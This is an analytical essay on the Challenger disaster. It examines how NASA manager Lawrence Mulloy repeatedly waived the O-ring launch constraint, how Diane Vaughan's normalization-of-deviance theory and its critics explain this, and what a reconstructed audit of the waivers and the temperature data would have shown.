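### Visible waivers or stricter ones

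If communication was the main problem, the obvious remedy was to require Marshall to tell Level II about every launch constraint and waiver. Aldrich could then have seen that Mulloy had waived the same constraint six times. If technical judgment was the problem, telling Aldrich would have helped only if he or someone else had applied a stricter standard to the reasons for flying.

The House committee doubted that knowing about the constraint would have made much practical difference. It had difficulty understanding why Aldrich and others were unfamiliar with Marshall's register, but they already knew about the erosion. Five of the six waived flights took place after the August briefing. The 1983 fail-safe waiver also supports the committee's view, since officials in Houston and Washington had signed it and the joint stayed as it was.

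The August briefing only partly tested visibility, however, because Headquarters did not hear about the launch constraint or its waivers. A manager who knew about them could have asked what would make Mulloy stop waiving the constraint.

More reporting could also bury important waivers among minor ones. The committee found that NASA already circulated so much information, with so little indication of its importance, that recipients had trouble "separating the wheat from the chaff". NASA listed 748 Criticality 1 items and 1,621 Criticality 1R items, and a waiver for any of them required extensive documents and approval up to Level I. But NASA did not estimate how likely each item was to fail, so the committee could not see how managers would know which ones most needed attention. It concluded that NASA could grant waivers "without assurance that an adequate level of safety has been achieved".

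The committee found that NASA's levels of management did not agree on what a launch constraint was or how to impose or waive one. Managers had often waived constraints after finding a reason to accept a problem instead of correcting it, and the reason was not always good engineering. NASA personnel suggested to the committee's staff that "launch constraint" might have been a poor name for a way of flagging problems. Mulloy's interpretation was similar, but it does not fit the 1980 memorandum.

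### The recommendations and NASA's first response

Both bodies recommended changes that would affect future waivers. The table lists the most relevant.

| Recommendation | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Review all Criticality 1 and 1R items and the analyses of hazards | Both |
| Write a policy on imposing and removing launch constraints | Rogers Commission |
| Set rigorous procedures for constraints, name the people responsible and define the criteria for a waiver | House committee |
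| Use "extreme caution" in waiving a constraint before correcting the problem, and base any waiver on rigorous analysis or tests that the program manager understands and accepts | House committee |
| Never waive a countdown limit without thoroughly understanding why it exists | House committee |
| Create a safety office that reports directly to NASA's Administrator | Rogers Commission; House committee agreed |
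| Record the main meetings before a launch | Both |

The requirement for the program manager's acceptance would have changed the 1985 procedure most. Mulloy could no longer have lifted the constraint on his own authority, because Aldrich would have had to understand and accept the reasons. The House committee's proposal combined visibility with a stricter standard.

The recommendation on countdown limits came from the morning of Challenger's launch, when a manager in the Mission Evaluation Room asked for a waiver of the 31°F lower temperature limit. The temperature rose above 31°F before launch, so nobody had to decide on the waiver. But the committee was concerned that at least two key managers had been ready to waive the limit without thoroughly understanding it.

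The committee also wanted the head of the new safety office to have the power to stop a flight at a readiness review or halt mission planning. That would have given someone outside the shuttle program a way to reject a waiver. But neither body proposed a limit on how many times NASA could waive the same constraint while the problem remained unsolved.

On 14 July 1986, NASA sent President Reagan its plan for carrying out the Commission's recommendations. By the time the House committee reported, NASA was re-examining its critical items and hazard analyses, had decided to create the safety office, and had moved the next launch from mid-1987 to early 1988. The committee called the plans "a step in the right direction" but said it was not clear what the safety office would do. It gave NASA until 15 February 1987 to report on its response to each recommendation.

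The committee also asked why panels of experts inside and outside NASA had reviewed the booster motor many times without catching the deficiencies in its testing, even though the agency's procedures for testing and certifying hardware were already very comprehensive. NASA had not yet answered, and the committee warned that the agency would not be able to prevent a similar breakdown unless it could.

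## Diane Vaughan's explanation and its critics

The 1986 investigators established that NASA and Thiokol had misjudged the seals for years, but they said less about why the experienced engineers who made those judgments had thought them sound. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Boston College, studied that question for about nine years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that engineers and managers had followed NASA's procedures and had gradually come to treat burned O-rings as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

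### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct, the opposite of what she later concluded. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), an article about how she reached her conclusions, she explains that she was looking for a case of organizational misconduct to compare with corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. She already had a theory that competition for scarce resources pushes organizations to break rules, their structure gives people the opportunity, and regulators fail to deter them. Challenger seemed to fit because the Commission had described schedule pressure, broken rules and withheld information. That suggested "amorally calculating" managers, who break a rule when they expect to gain more than they risk.

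Vaughan tested this by checking the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report against NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she concluded that all three actions had complied with the procedures, so she discarded her hypothesis and started over.

Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of those interviewed had never testified before the Commission. She waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers because she wanted to know enough to ask them questions the Commission had not asked.

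Feynman was astonished to see the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, the only charts the Commission had examined. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then found a 1981 document from Johnson's safety division that explained it. Because the shuttle was experimental, some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and before each launch they had to decide whether to accept it. The phrase therefore showed that they had completed a required procedure. This explains the wording that astonished Feynman, but it does not answer his main objection, that surviving one flight with a burned ring is poor evidence about the next.

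Vaughan similarly concluded that Mulloy was following the rules when he issued six waivers in a row. The commissioners used "waive" as a verb, she writes, as if he had simply ignored the launch constraint. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that an extra review had taken place and that managers had allowed an exception to a rule. On her reading, a constraint was meant to ensure that a problem got this extra review, not to halt flights.

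Vaughan also thought the Commission had misread the engineers' warnings. Ray's 1977 study called "no change" unacceptable, and she points out that this was not the same as calling the joint itself unacceptable. She is right about that study, but in January 1979 Ray and Miller called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable".

Vaughan's argument about Boisjoly is weaker. She writes that "catastrophe" was an official NASA category for the effects of a failure, applied to more than 700 shuttle parts, and that the word had lost its force through repetition. But Boisjoly had spelled out that he meant loss of human life. He was writing to a vice president at Thiokol, and according to *The Challenger Accident*, no Marshall official saw the memos in which the seal team complained to its management, so those memos are not evidence of how NASA's managers reacted to the word.

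### How burned rings became normal

In Vaughan's theory, "deviance" means hardware that did not perform as its designers had predicted. It does not mean people breaking rules. She found that NASA and Thiokol handled these departures in a sequence of five steps, which repeated from launch to launch. The decision to fly 41-C after the damage to 41-B shows how it worked:

1. A signal of danger appears. In February 1984, 41-B returned with erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint.
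2. Officials acknowledge the danger. Marshall opened a problem record for field-joint erosion.
3. Engineers review the evidence. Thiokol calculated the deepest erosion it thought possible and showed in the laboratory that a ring with slightly more rubber missing would still seal.
4. Officials accept the risk. Marshall's review board agreed to fly 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", and Level I agreed in late March.
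5. The shuttle flies. 41-C launched on 6 April and came home safely.

The fourth step changed the standard for later flights. Any hot gas on a ring had previously been a departure from the design, but now a ring could lose up to 0.090 inches and still be within the limit. 41-C came back with a nozzle ring that had lost 0.034 inches, which would have been alarming under the old standard but was well within the new one. When Thiokol and Marshall had to justify flying after 51-C, they cited the review that had cleared 41-C.

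Mulloy's statements support this account. He told investigators that the joint "wasn't performing to the standards that we set for ourselves", so he knew in 1984 that the project was accepting less than it had wanted. According to *The Challenger Accident*, he later explained that because the risk of erosion was "accepted and indeed expected", the project no longer counted it as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

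In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), Vaughan writes that the critical decision was the first one, in 1981, when engineers found unexpected damage and judged it acceptable. That damage, on STS-2, was the first departure, but Marshall skipped most of the formal steps that time. Marshall first went through the full sequence in March 1984, and the House committee dated the decisive mistake to the same month.

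The sequence also fits the launch constraint, but only loosely. The constraint was an official acknowledgment of danger, and each waiver was an official acceptance of it. For 51-F, however, Level I accepted the danger before it was officially acknowledged. For the next five flights, the constraint stayed in place and Mulloy waived it each time, so the sequence no longer had to begin with a new alarm.

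In *System Effects*, a chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents, Vaughan argues that engineers did not see the O-ring damage as a warning because the signals were hard to read. Some were mixed, because a flight without damage after a damaged one suggested that engineers had fixed the fault. Others were weak, because the cause seemed unlikely to recur, as with the cold before 51-C. Eventually damage became so frequent that people took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

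The flight record supports only part of this. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan writes that most launches had no booster anomalies. That is true of the field joints, which had damage on 7 of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Including nozzle joints and heat marks raises the count to 14 of 23, and to 9 of the 10 flights from 51-C onward. By the second half of 1985, flights without anomalies were too rare to suggest that anyone had fixed the problem, so habit is a better explanation for the period of the waivers.

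### The culture of production

Vaughan uses two more concepts to explain why the pattern lasted. One is the "culture of production," a set of beliefs about good work that people brought from the engineering profession and from NASA's history. Vaughan separates it into three demands in the 1998 article. The first, inherited from the Apollo program, was for rigorous, quantitative evidence. The second was for attention to cost and schedule, because NASA had won approval for the shuttle in the 1970s by promising Congress that it would fly often and largely pay for itself. The third was for attention to procedure, which increased when NASA began to rely heavily on contractors and this created a great deal of paperwork.

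In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure could affect engineers' decisions without anyone ordering them to cut corners. Engineers were trained to expect compromises between safety, cost and time, and everyone could see colleagues working nights and weekends. The chief engineer of the booster project told Vaughan in 1992 that "you've got to have obviously a strong reason to go in and redesign something". A manager on the project told her of spending far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings".

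Vaughan's theory explains why Mulloy's decisions to waive the constraint could feel responsible. He had calculations and laboratory results, he kept the launch on schedule, and someone in the project office initialed the record. Vaughan argues that following procedure reassured people that their risk assessments were correct. If so, the waiver procedure may have made the danger harder to see, because each completed entry was evidence of care.

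Chris Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, remembered NASA's culture differently. He said in 1991 that in human spaceflight "you never fly with a known problem", and called it a cardinal sin to have kept flying after both rings in a joint had burned. Kraft was speaking with hindsight, and Vaughan's charts show that NASA accepted known risks in many parts of the shuttle. Still, his view makes it doubtful that everyone at NASA would have found the waivers normal.

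Mulloy's recollection in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* also complicates her account of an agency burdened by procedure. Until the accident, he said, "We were inventing as we went along, so we had a lot of freedom." Both descriptions could be accurate, since Mulloy had to produce a lot of paperwork but could also lift a launch constraint on his own authority.

### Structural secrecy

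Vaughan explains the silence above Level III with her other concept, "structural secrecy." She means that the way an organization divides its work keeps people from understanding what happens elsewhere in it, even when nobody is hiding anything. At NASA, the lowest review involved a thick package of engineering charts and a day of argument, which shrank to about two pages and ten minutes at the top review. The safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money and information, and senior managers could challenge only what the project had chosen to show them.

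The concept works well for the O-ring damage. Headquarters knew that rings were burning, but mainly through people who had already decided that the burning was acceptable. *The Challenger Accident* reports, for example, that Mulloy told Level I on 18 November 1985 that the damage to 61-A was "within previously accepted experience". The Commission, however, found no mention of that damage at the Level I review for the next flight, so the two accounts conflict. If *The Challenger Accident* is right, the statement that informed senior managers of the damage also gave them a reason to disregard it.

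Vaughan's explanation works less well for the launch constraint. Marshall was required to tell Level II about launch constraints, and such rules exist to get important information past the barriers she describes. Mulloy decided what to highlight, and he left the constraint out. Shortened presentations cannot explain the omission, because the constraint would have taken one line.

Vaughan also finds structural secrecy on the night before the launch. When Thiokol's staff left the teleconference to confer, nobody at Marshall or Kennedy could hear that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that many people at those two sites supported them. According to Vaughan's 2024 article, some of those supporters were already preparing to cancel the launch. This is one of her most valuable findings, because she combined interviews that the participants had never been able to compare. When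 she sent them her draft, some were shocked to learn what had been happening at the other sites.

### Did the waivers break the rules?

Vaughan and the Commission agree that Mulloy repeatedly waived the constraint. The Commission regarded the six waivers as a failure of the system, made worse by Marshall's silence, while Vaughan regarded them as six completed reviews and wrote in a 1998 article, "No rule violations occurred."

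Vaughan blames the Commission's errors on its working conditions. It had only a few months to investigate, it relied on investigators' summaries, and its members searched a huge archive by name and keyword. Hindsight also influenced its choice of witnesses. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favored it.

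Vaughan is right about the form of the waivers. Mulloy did not break the 1980 rule by granting all six. The rule allowed waivers, he had the authority to grant them, and each was recorded in the register.

Vaughan probably exaggerates how badly the commissioners misunderstood the waivers. Rogers said during the questioning that somebody could waive a constraint for a particular flight. Vaughan also describes seeing the commissioners' anger on a video of the public hearings, but the Commission took its main testimony on the waivers in a closed session after those hearings. She may have watched a recording of that session. She was still making the same criticism four decades after the accident, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine, winter 2025–26), where she recalls reading an exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager and realizing that the Commission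 "did not understand the language" the manager was using.

Vaughan's case is weaker on the substance of the rule. The 1980 memorandum required good reason to believe that the problem would not occur, and the 51-F entry gave none. Her own definition in the 2004 article also undercuts her case, because she describes a constraint as a response to an issue "serious enough to justify a decision not to launch" but states a few lines later that its purpose was not to halt flight.

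Vaughan accurately describes how Mulloy and his colleagues used launch constraints by 1985, but the written rule was stricter. Her own theory could explain the difference, since people can lower their standard for a rule just as they can for a seal. But she took the relaxed meaning to be the rule, and so found that everyone had complied.

Marshall's failure to report the constraint to Level II is the clearest evidence against Vaughan's claim that the booster group "unfailingly" followed the rules. Other evidence against it includes the missing problem record for STS-2 and the closure that Wear never initialed.

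None of this amounts to a cover-up. Mulloy sat through the August briefing in Washington where Thiokol presented the whole history of the seals, which he would hardly have done if he had been trying to hide the problem.

So Marshall broke a rule, probably without anyone intending to deceive. This contradicts Vaughan's claim of perfect conformity, but it does little to weaken the rest of her theory, because a manager who no longer thinks a formal launch constraint is worth reporting is a good example of normalization.

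### The Marshall history's defense

*The Challenger Accident* agrees with Vaughan that the Commission made too much of bad communication, but goes further in defending the managers. It argues that they had studied the joints, concluded that the joints were safe and reported this to senior officials, so they did not predict the accident "and could not have prevented it". Even Ray, the joint's most persistent critic, told investigators that communication at Marshall was very good and that he felt free to telephone anybody.

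This is persuasive as a reply to the charge of concealment but fails as a reply to the charge of bad judgment, because the managers' belief that the joint was safe is what needs explaining. The same history quotes an interview from about two years after the accident in which Mulloy, who had signed off on the waivers, gave up much of his earlier defense and came close to Vaughan's theory. He said that if there was "a fatal error" in engineering judgment, it was accepting the damage to 51-B. He thought there was "something drastically wrong" when a part that should suffer no damage was badly burned "and you conclude it's okay".

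### Culture or power

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that power explained the disaster better than culture, which Vaughan had emphasized. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow had argued that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that serious failures are unavoidable. Vaughan called Challenger a normal accident of this kind in her book, but Perrow disagreed. In his view, managers had used their authority to overrule engineers who had none. However, Silbey's (2009) review of research on "safety culture" lists both Perrow and Vaughan among the sociologists who treat that idea skeptically.

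There is plenty of evidence for Perrow's view. The night before the launch, four Thiokol managers excluded the engineers from the decision and made it themselves. In earlier years the pressure was subtler. Miller explained that after raising a concern with his superiors, "you don't push the point and try to back them in a corner". Jerry Peoples, a Marshall engineer, remembered managers listening politely to presentations on the O-rings and sometimes looking bored. Ben Powers, another Marshall engineer, said that after being turned down repeatedly, he and his colleagues accepted that the design would not change.

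Thiokol's managers had little financial reason to listen. According to a sociologist quoted in *The Challenger Accident*, the company's contract offered a fee of up to 14 percent of the contract's value for savings and prompt delivery, but at most 1 percent for safety. NASA imposed no penalties for the burned rings. To get extra money for the redesign, Thiokol would have had to file a request that amounted to admitting its design had failed.

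Vaughan's best reply is that power does not explain the years before the teleconference. The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had prepared the risk assessments that supported earlier flights. Even in the summer of 1985, Boisjoly asked for a stronger team rather than a halt to flights, and McDonald recommended continuing to fly in his presentation in Washington. But Powers's account shows that this reply has a limit, because people who have lost an argument many times may stop making it, and their silence then looks like agreement to outsiders.

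Vaughan paid more attention to power in her later work. In the chapter on the two shuttle accidents, she criticizes the Commission for not mentioning "the power that managers wielded over engineers". Her 2024 article compares NASA with air traffic control, which was also short of money but remained much safer. The controllers have a union, and since the 1990s they have had a legal right to help design and introduce new technology. When a new radar facility near Boston worked badly, controllers and managers argued over the problems and rebuilt the control room together. Vaughan presents this as a difference in how the two organizations work, but the controllers' legal right to take part is surely a form of power.

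The two explanations imply different remedies for the waivers. If Mulloy had simply absorbed a shared belief, giving the decision to someone else at Marshall would have changed little. If the problem was that one manager could both impose and lift the constraint, someone outside the project needed the authority to refuse a waiver.

### Mistake and responsibility

Boisjoly also read Vaughan's draft and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan reports that he was the only person she had interviewed who objected to her interpretation, and that he felt it stripped him of his capacity to act. His own account of the night, *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, begins with the engineers' effort that day to persuade their managers to stop the launch. McDonald also acted independently when he refused to sign the launch recommendation. Both men had spent years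 in the culture that Vaughan describes, but it did not determine their actions.

Allinson's review, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), is the harshest published version of this criticism. Allinson objects to the word "mistake", which he thinks suggests a harmless slip, and argues that following a bad rule excuses nobody. He quotes Vaughan's own statement that top NASA officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system" and asks how that can be part of the banality of office life. He also points out that nobody had told the crew about the O-rings, so they had no chance to refuse the risk.

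Vaughan argues that the burden of proof shifted on the night before the launch because Thiokol had departed from the norm by recommending against launching. Allinson's strongest objection is that the burden always belongs to those who want to launch, since no engineer can prove that a flight is certain to fail. A 1980 NASA rule supports his position.

He overstates other points. He writes that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against flying, but no such vote took place, and Vaughan found engineers on the call who favored the launch. He also treats her as claiming that the participants had no choice, but in the sentence he quotes, she writes only that it was "unlikely" they would have decided otherwise.

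Vaughan responds that explaining a decision is different from excusing it, and that blame alone would not have made the shuttle safer. In the 2004 article, she argues that firing or moving the managers would leave their successors under the same pressures. This is a good argument against stopping at individual blame, but it does not show that individuals bore none. Although the culture made each waiver easy to grant, Mulloy still chose to grant it. He had refused to fly STS-9 with suspect nozzles, so he knew how to say no and had the authority to do it.

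Critics who say that Vaughan's theory spreads blame too thinly therefore have a point about the waivers in particular. It is easy to identify who lifted the launch constraint, even if it may be hard to say who was responsible for a belief that dozens of engineers came to share over several years.

### How far the concept stretches

Vaughan encouraged people to apply the normalization of deviance widely. When her book came out, she told Davies (*Risk in the rules*, 1996) that it "applies across the board", from organizations as large as NASA to families. By 2004 she was applying it to couples who miss the signs that a relationship is ending, social workers who get used to evidence of abuse in foster homes, and the shift away from Victorian attitudes toward sex. She concluded that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change".

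If the normalization of deviance is part of all change, the concept alone is not enough to judge when to worry. Engineers are supposed to revise their expectations as they learn, and sometimes a part is stronger than its designers thought. To distinguish learning from drift, someone has to compare the latest result with both the original standard and the last exception, and ask what new knowledge justifies the difference. In March 1984 Thiokol had at least some new knowledge, from a calculation and a laboratory test. After mission 51-B showed that a primary O-ring might never seal, the project raised its estimate of the worst damage and accepted the higher level too.

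Popular accounts often miss Vaughan's meaning. For the disaster's fortieth anniversary, Columbia Magazine, published by the university where she now teaches, described her idea as a process in which departures from "safety protocols" become ingrained. In her theory, the hardware departed from expectations while people followed their protocols. The magazine's version is close to the rule-breaking explanation she rejected in the thirteenth month of her research.

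Vaughan's own summary in the same article is also more favorable to NASA than the record of the waivers. She says that after each flight the engineers "would determine what had gone wrong" and "fix it so it didn't happen again". They did try this after some early flights, but erosion came back four times on the six flights that Mulloy cleared by waiver.

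## What an audit of the exceptions would have shown

Nobody audited the O-ring waivers while the shuttle was flying under them. Quality staff confirmed that managers had discussed the problem at each readiness review, but no one outside the booster project judged the reasons for flying or compared one waiver with the next. Any account of what an audit would have found is therefore a reconstruction, and is fair only if it relies on records from the time: dated entries in Marshall's register, inspection results, review charts, letters and test reports.

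This excludes some familiar evidence. The Marshall document that applied the constraint to all O-ring anomalies is dated 19 March 1986, seven weeks after the accident. The Rogers Commission also drew its graphs of damage against temperature after the accident, although the flights they cover had already taken place. The register's entries survive on printouts from early 1986, so the reconstruction assumes that staff dated the entries correctly.

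### Design and operation

An exception is any permitted departure from a safety rule or review. In an exception audit, someone outside the project reviews a set of exceptions to establish who allowed each one, on what evidence, for how long, and what happened afterwards. Repeat exceptions, in which managers waive the same rule again for the same unresolved reason, need particular attention because each approval can look sound by itself.

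A safety control can fail in its design or in its operation. An auditor tests the design by asking whether the procedure would stop an unsafe launch if everyone followed it, and tests the operation by checking whether people followed it.

The launch constraint was flawed in both design and operation. Its design let Mulloy impose and lift it himself as many times as he liked, even if everyone followed the rules. In operation, Marshall did not tell Level II about the constraint, and the entry for 51-F did not state that the problem would not occur on that flight, the reason the 1980 rule required.

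The distinction also helps explain why Vaughan and the Commission disagreed about the six waivers. Vaughan mostly examined how the constraint operated, while the Commission also questioned its design.

### Six waivers and one launch without a waiver

The table applies six tests to each flight. "Silent" means that the testimony and documents published by the Commission do not settle the point.

| Mission | Constraint on record | Approver outside the booster project | Reason for flying | Fix shown to work before launch | Constraint reported to Level II | Problem closed with evidence |
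|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | Yes | No | New | No | No | Still open |
| 51-I | Yes | No | Silent | No | No | Still open |
| 51-J | Yes | No | Silent | No | No | Still open |
| 61-A | Yes | No | Silent | No | No | Still open |
| 61-B | Yes | No | Silent | No | No | Still open |
| 61-C | Yes | No | Silent | No | No | Still open |
| 51-L | No | No waiver on record | None on record | No | No | No; closed on the basis of a plan |

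The reasons for the five later waivers are left blank because the Commission's hearing covered only one entry in detail. Kehrli and Mulloy both went through the reasons for the 51-F waiver, and Kehrli then said separate entries had lifted the constraint for the other flights. Mulloy testified that the document gave a rationale throughout. The project probably reused its arguments, but an auditor would have had to read all six entries to establish that.

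The column on the fix involves some judgment. The project's remedy, the 200-pound leak check, had already failed to prevent erosion on 51-D and 51-G. The Commission's list of damage also shows that gas got past both primary nozzle rings on 51-G, a milder form of the failure that the higher pressure was supposed to prevent. The deepest erosion on 51-G was only 0.023 inches and the secondary rings were unharmed, so the new check may have made the failures less severe. The Commission found no reference to the 51-G damage in any readiness review.

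The project waived the constraint on all six flights for which it recorded a decision, and reported none of the six waivers to Level II. Nozzle-joint erosion recurred on four of those flights, and hot gas heated an O-ring on a fifth. The joint's design did not change in the 197 days between the recording of the constraint on 10 July 1985 and the closure entry on 23 January 1986.

Six approvals and no refusals do not prove that the decisions were wrong. Wear told the Commission that when he or a colleague was not satisfied with the data on a problem, engineers did more work until that person was satisfied. Mulloy similarly said that when a rationale was not accepted, the result was usually a delay until enough data became available to fly. A project that worked this way could approve every request for good reasons. But that explanation applies when the extra work solves the problem. The O-ring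 problem stayed open, so an auditor would have had reason to examine the arguments behind the approvals.

### How the damage disappeared from the briefings

An auditor could also have compared the damage engineers found after each flight launched under a waiver with the description reviewers heard before the next flight. The Commission's appendix on the readiness reviews includes both.

| Waived flight | Damage | Next review | What reviewers heard |
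|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | Heat effect on one nozzle ring | Level I, 15 August | No nozzle O-ring damage |
| 51-I | One nozzle ring eroded in two places, by 0.064 and 0.030 inches | Level I, 26 September | "within experience base" |
| 51-J | None | Marshall, 15 October | Performance "nominal" |
| 61-A | One nozzle ring eroded by 0.075 inches; blow-by in two field joints | Level I, 18 November | Nozzle erosion "Within previously accepted experience" |
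| 61-B | Nozzle rings eroded by 0.039 and 0.017 inches; blow-by past one of them | Level I, 11 December | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C | One nozzle ring eroded by 0.011 inches and blow-by past the other; one field ring eroded by 0.004 inches | Level I, 15 January | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

Thiokol had predicted in February that a primary nozzle O-ring would lose at most 0.070 inches to erosion, but one on 61-A lost 0.075. The only earlier flight with deeper nozzle-joint erosion was 51-B, whose O-ring failure had led to the constraint. The damage on 61-A was therefore within previous experience only if the project counted the failure it was supposed to prevent from recurring.

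The Commission's main report and *The Challenger Accident* also disagree on whether Level I heard about the 61-A damage. The main report was wrong, because the same line, quoted in the Commission's own appendix, has Mulloy's words about the nozzle ring. But the line does not mention the blow-by in the two field joints, which was the first since 51-C.

The 61-B damage dropped out of the review briefings within nine days. On 2 December the booster project's board heard the damage described. On 4 December Mulloy told the next board up that O-ring performance was within the experience base, and on 11 December the reviewers at Headquarters heard that there were no anomalies.

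All the Marshall reviews for Challenger's flight took place before anyone could examine the boosters from 61-C. If Mulloy's dates are right, nobody had looked inside the 61-C joints when the Level I reviewers heard on 15 January that there were no anomalies. An auditor could have asked for the inspection date without knowing anything about seals.

### Errors in the register

An audit that started from a list of waivers would have depended on the register behind the list, which had gaps. The register had no record of the erosion on STS-2, the deepest in any field joint before Challenger, and the damage from 61-C never received a number. The field-joint O-ring on 61-C had lost only 0.004 inches, but the missing entry mattered because 61-C was the fourth cold launch to damage a field joint.

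The register also still listed the field joint under its old grade, 1R. Bunn, Marshall's quality director, told the Commission this was "just a sheer quality escape", NASA's phrase for a defect that inspectors should have caught. Under the 1980 rule, an open problem of either grade was automatically a launch constraint, so the wrong grade does not explain why the field joint had none.

That missing constraint was the most important error. Anyone comparing the joint's grade with the launch constraint entry on record A07934 could have seen that the omission broke the 1980 rule.

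Shuttles flew fourteen times between the opening of that record in February 1984 and Challenger's last launch. Under the rule as written, each flight needed a reason to believe that field-joint erosion would not recur, and the record has no waiver for any of them. These flights outnumbered the six waivers of the nozzle-joint constraint, and they involved the joint whose failure destroyed Challenger. An auditor who examined only approved exceptions would have missed them. To find them, the auditor had to start with every open problem on a critical part and ask why it was not stopping a launch.

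An audit would have had a harder time establishing which reporting rules Marshall had broken. In October 1981, Level II sent the projects a letter telling them to bring flight anomalies to a board in Houston, with a signed form for each. Marshall regarded O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the letter seemed to apply. But the sample form was marked "Flight Test", NASA had declared the shuttle operational in late 1982, and Level II had cut its reporting requirements in March 1983. Marshall could reasonably have thought the letter had lapsed. The Commission found little agreement within NASA about which reporting document applied to which problem. The duty to report launch constraints was clearer, because a separate NASA document stated it outright.

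### The same audit on three dates

An auditor on 1 September 1985, when the constraint was 53 days old and Mulloy had waived it twice, would already have had most of the evidence. The auditor could have found that the project was approving its own exceptions, that Houston did not know, and that the reasons for the 51-F waiver cited a 100-pound leak check after engineers had blamed that check for the failure. Thiokol's August briefing had covered all the earlier erosion, so the results of the 200-pound check on 51-D and 51-G were available. The register also showed that the field joint had no constraint and the wrong grade. Thiokol had just written to Marshall about the bench test in which cold rubber failed to spring back.

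Two waivers within a month were not yet convincing evidence of a problem on their own. They could mean only that engineers needed a little more time, and Thiokol had just announced its task force. 51-I had launched five days earlier, and nobody had yet presented its damage at a review.

By 1 December, Mulloy had waived the constraint five times. Results from four of those flights showed two eroded nozzle O-rings, one of them eroded more than the February prediction. Gas had also blown past two primary O-rings in the field joints on 61-A. The phrase about experience had appeared in one review after another, and Thiokol still had no fix. An auditor with access to the company's internal reports would have read Ebeling's plea for help and Boisjoly's complaint that the team lacked support.

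This was probably the best date to intervene. The exception had clearly become routine, two launches remained before the accident, and Thiokol had not yet asked Marshall to close the problem.

On the morning of 27 January, an auditor would have found the unsolved problem listed in the register as closed, on the basis of a plan and without Wear's initials. Mulloy would have agreed that closing it was a mistake, but he could then have reopened the record and waived the constraint a seventh time before the launch.

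### Why the waivers did not point to the cold

An audit that checked only signatures and authority could have passed all six waivers and failed only the 51-L closure. To find anything wrong with the waivers, an auditor would have had to compare the reasons given for them with the flight results.

Even that would not naturally have drawn attention to temperature. The failure behind the constraint had happened at 75°F, and nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather. The evidence that cold was dangerous was in the field-joint results, where the Commission counted damage on all four of the colder flights but only three of the 20 warmer ones. Including nozzle joints raises the total for the warmer flights to ten of 20, which makes the contrast much weaker.

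Dividing the flights by leak-check pressure helps separate the two problems. These counts are based on the Commission's list, exclude STS-4 because its boosters sank, and include heat marks as well as erosion and blow-by.

| Joint and leak-check pressure | Damaged flights at 66°F or above | Damaged flights at 63°F or below |
|---|---|---|
| Field joints, 50 or 100 pounds | 1 of 8 | No flights |
| Field joints, 200 pounds | 2 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
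| Nozzle joints, 50 pounds | 1 of 7 | No flights |
| Nozzle joints, 100 pounds | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Nozzle joints, 200 pounds | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |

On the warmer flights, nozzle-joint damage became more common as the leak-check pressure rose, while field-joint damage barely changed. An auditor of the nozzle-joint record would therefore have suspected the leak check. The auditor would have had to study the field joint to suspect the cold, but that joint had no launch constraint and no waivers to attract attention.

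The Commission's own list shows field-joint damage on six of the 15 missions flown before Challenger after NASA raised the leak-check pressure for those joints to 200 pounds per square inch. This contradicts the Commission's statement that more than half of those missions had such damage. The six included the four cold launches. NASA never launched in the cold after a low-pressure check, so the flight record cannot fully separate the effect of cold from that of higher pressure.

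The pattern of joint damage on cold flights was visible months before the accident. By 1 September 1985, engineers had examined boosters from 18 flights and found field-joint damage on five, including the three coldest. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the five was about 1 in 80. By 27 January 1986, engineers had found damage on seven of 23 flights, including the four coldest, and the corresponding chance was about 1 in 250.

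These odds make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because whoever draws the line between warm and cold has already seen at which temperatures the damage occurred. An auditor would also have had to ask for joint temperatures on the undamaged flights. Bunn told the Commission that once someone assembled the data properly, it "just jumps off the page at you", but he said this after the accident, when he knew what to look for.

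### How much the statistics could have predicted

A more thorough analysis of the same 23 flights appears in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). The committee used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the chance of a yes-or-no event depends on other quantities. Here the event was erosion of a primary field-joint ring, and the other quantities were joint temperature and leak-check pressure. With the pressure at 200 pounds, the fitted equation was:

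ln[p / (1 − p)] = 8.3 − 0.17t

In this equation, p is the chance that a particular ring erodes and t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The equation puts that chance at about 1 percent at 75°F, 33 percent at 53°F and 95 percent at 31°F. The two boosters had six field joints in total, so it predicts about two eroded rings at 53°F and nearly six at 31°F. Engineers found two eroded rings on 51-C, whose joints were at 53°F at launch.

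The committee found that temperature had a statistically significant effect but leak-check pressure did not. It called the second result curious, given the Commission's emphasis on holes in the putty.

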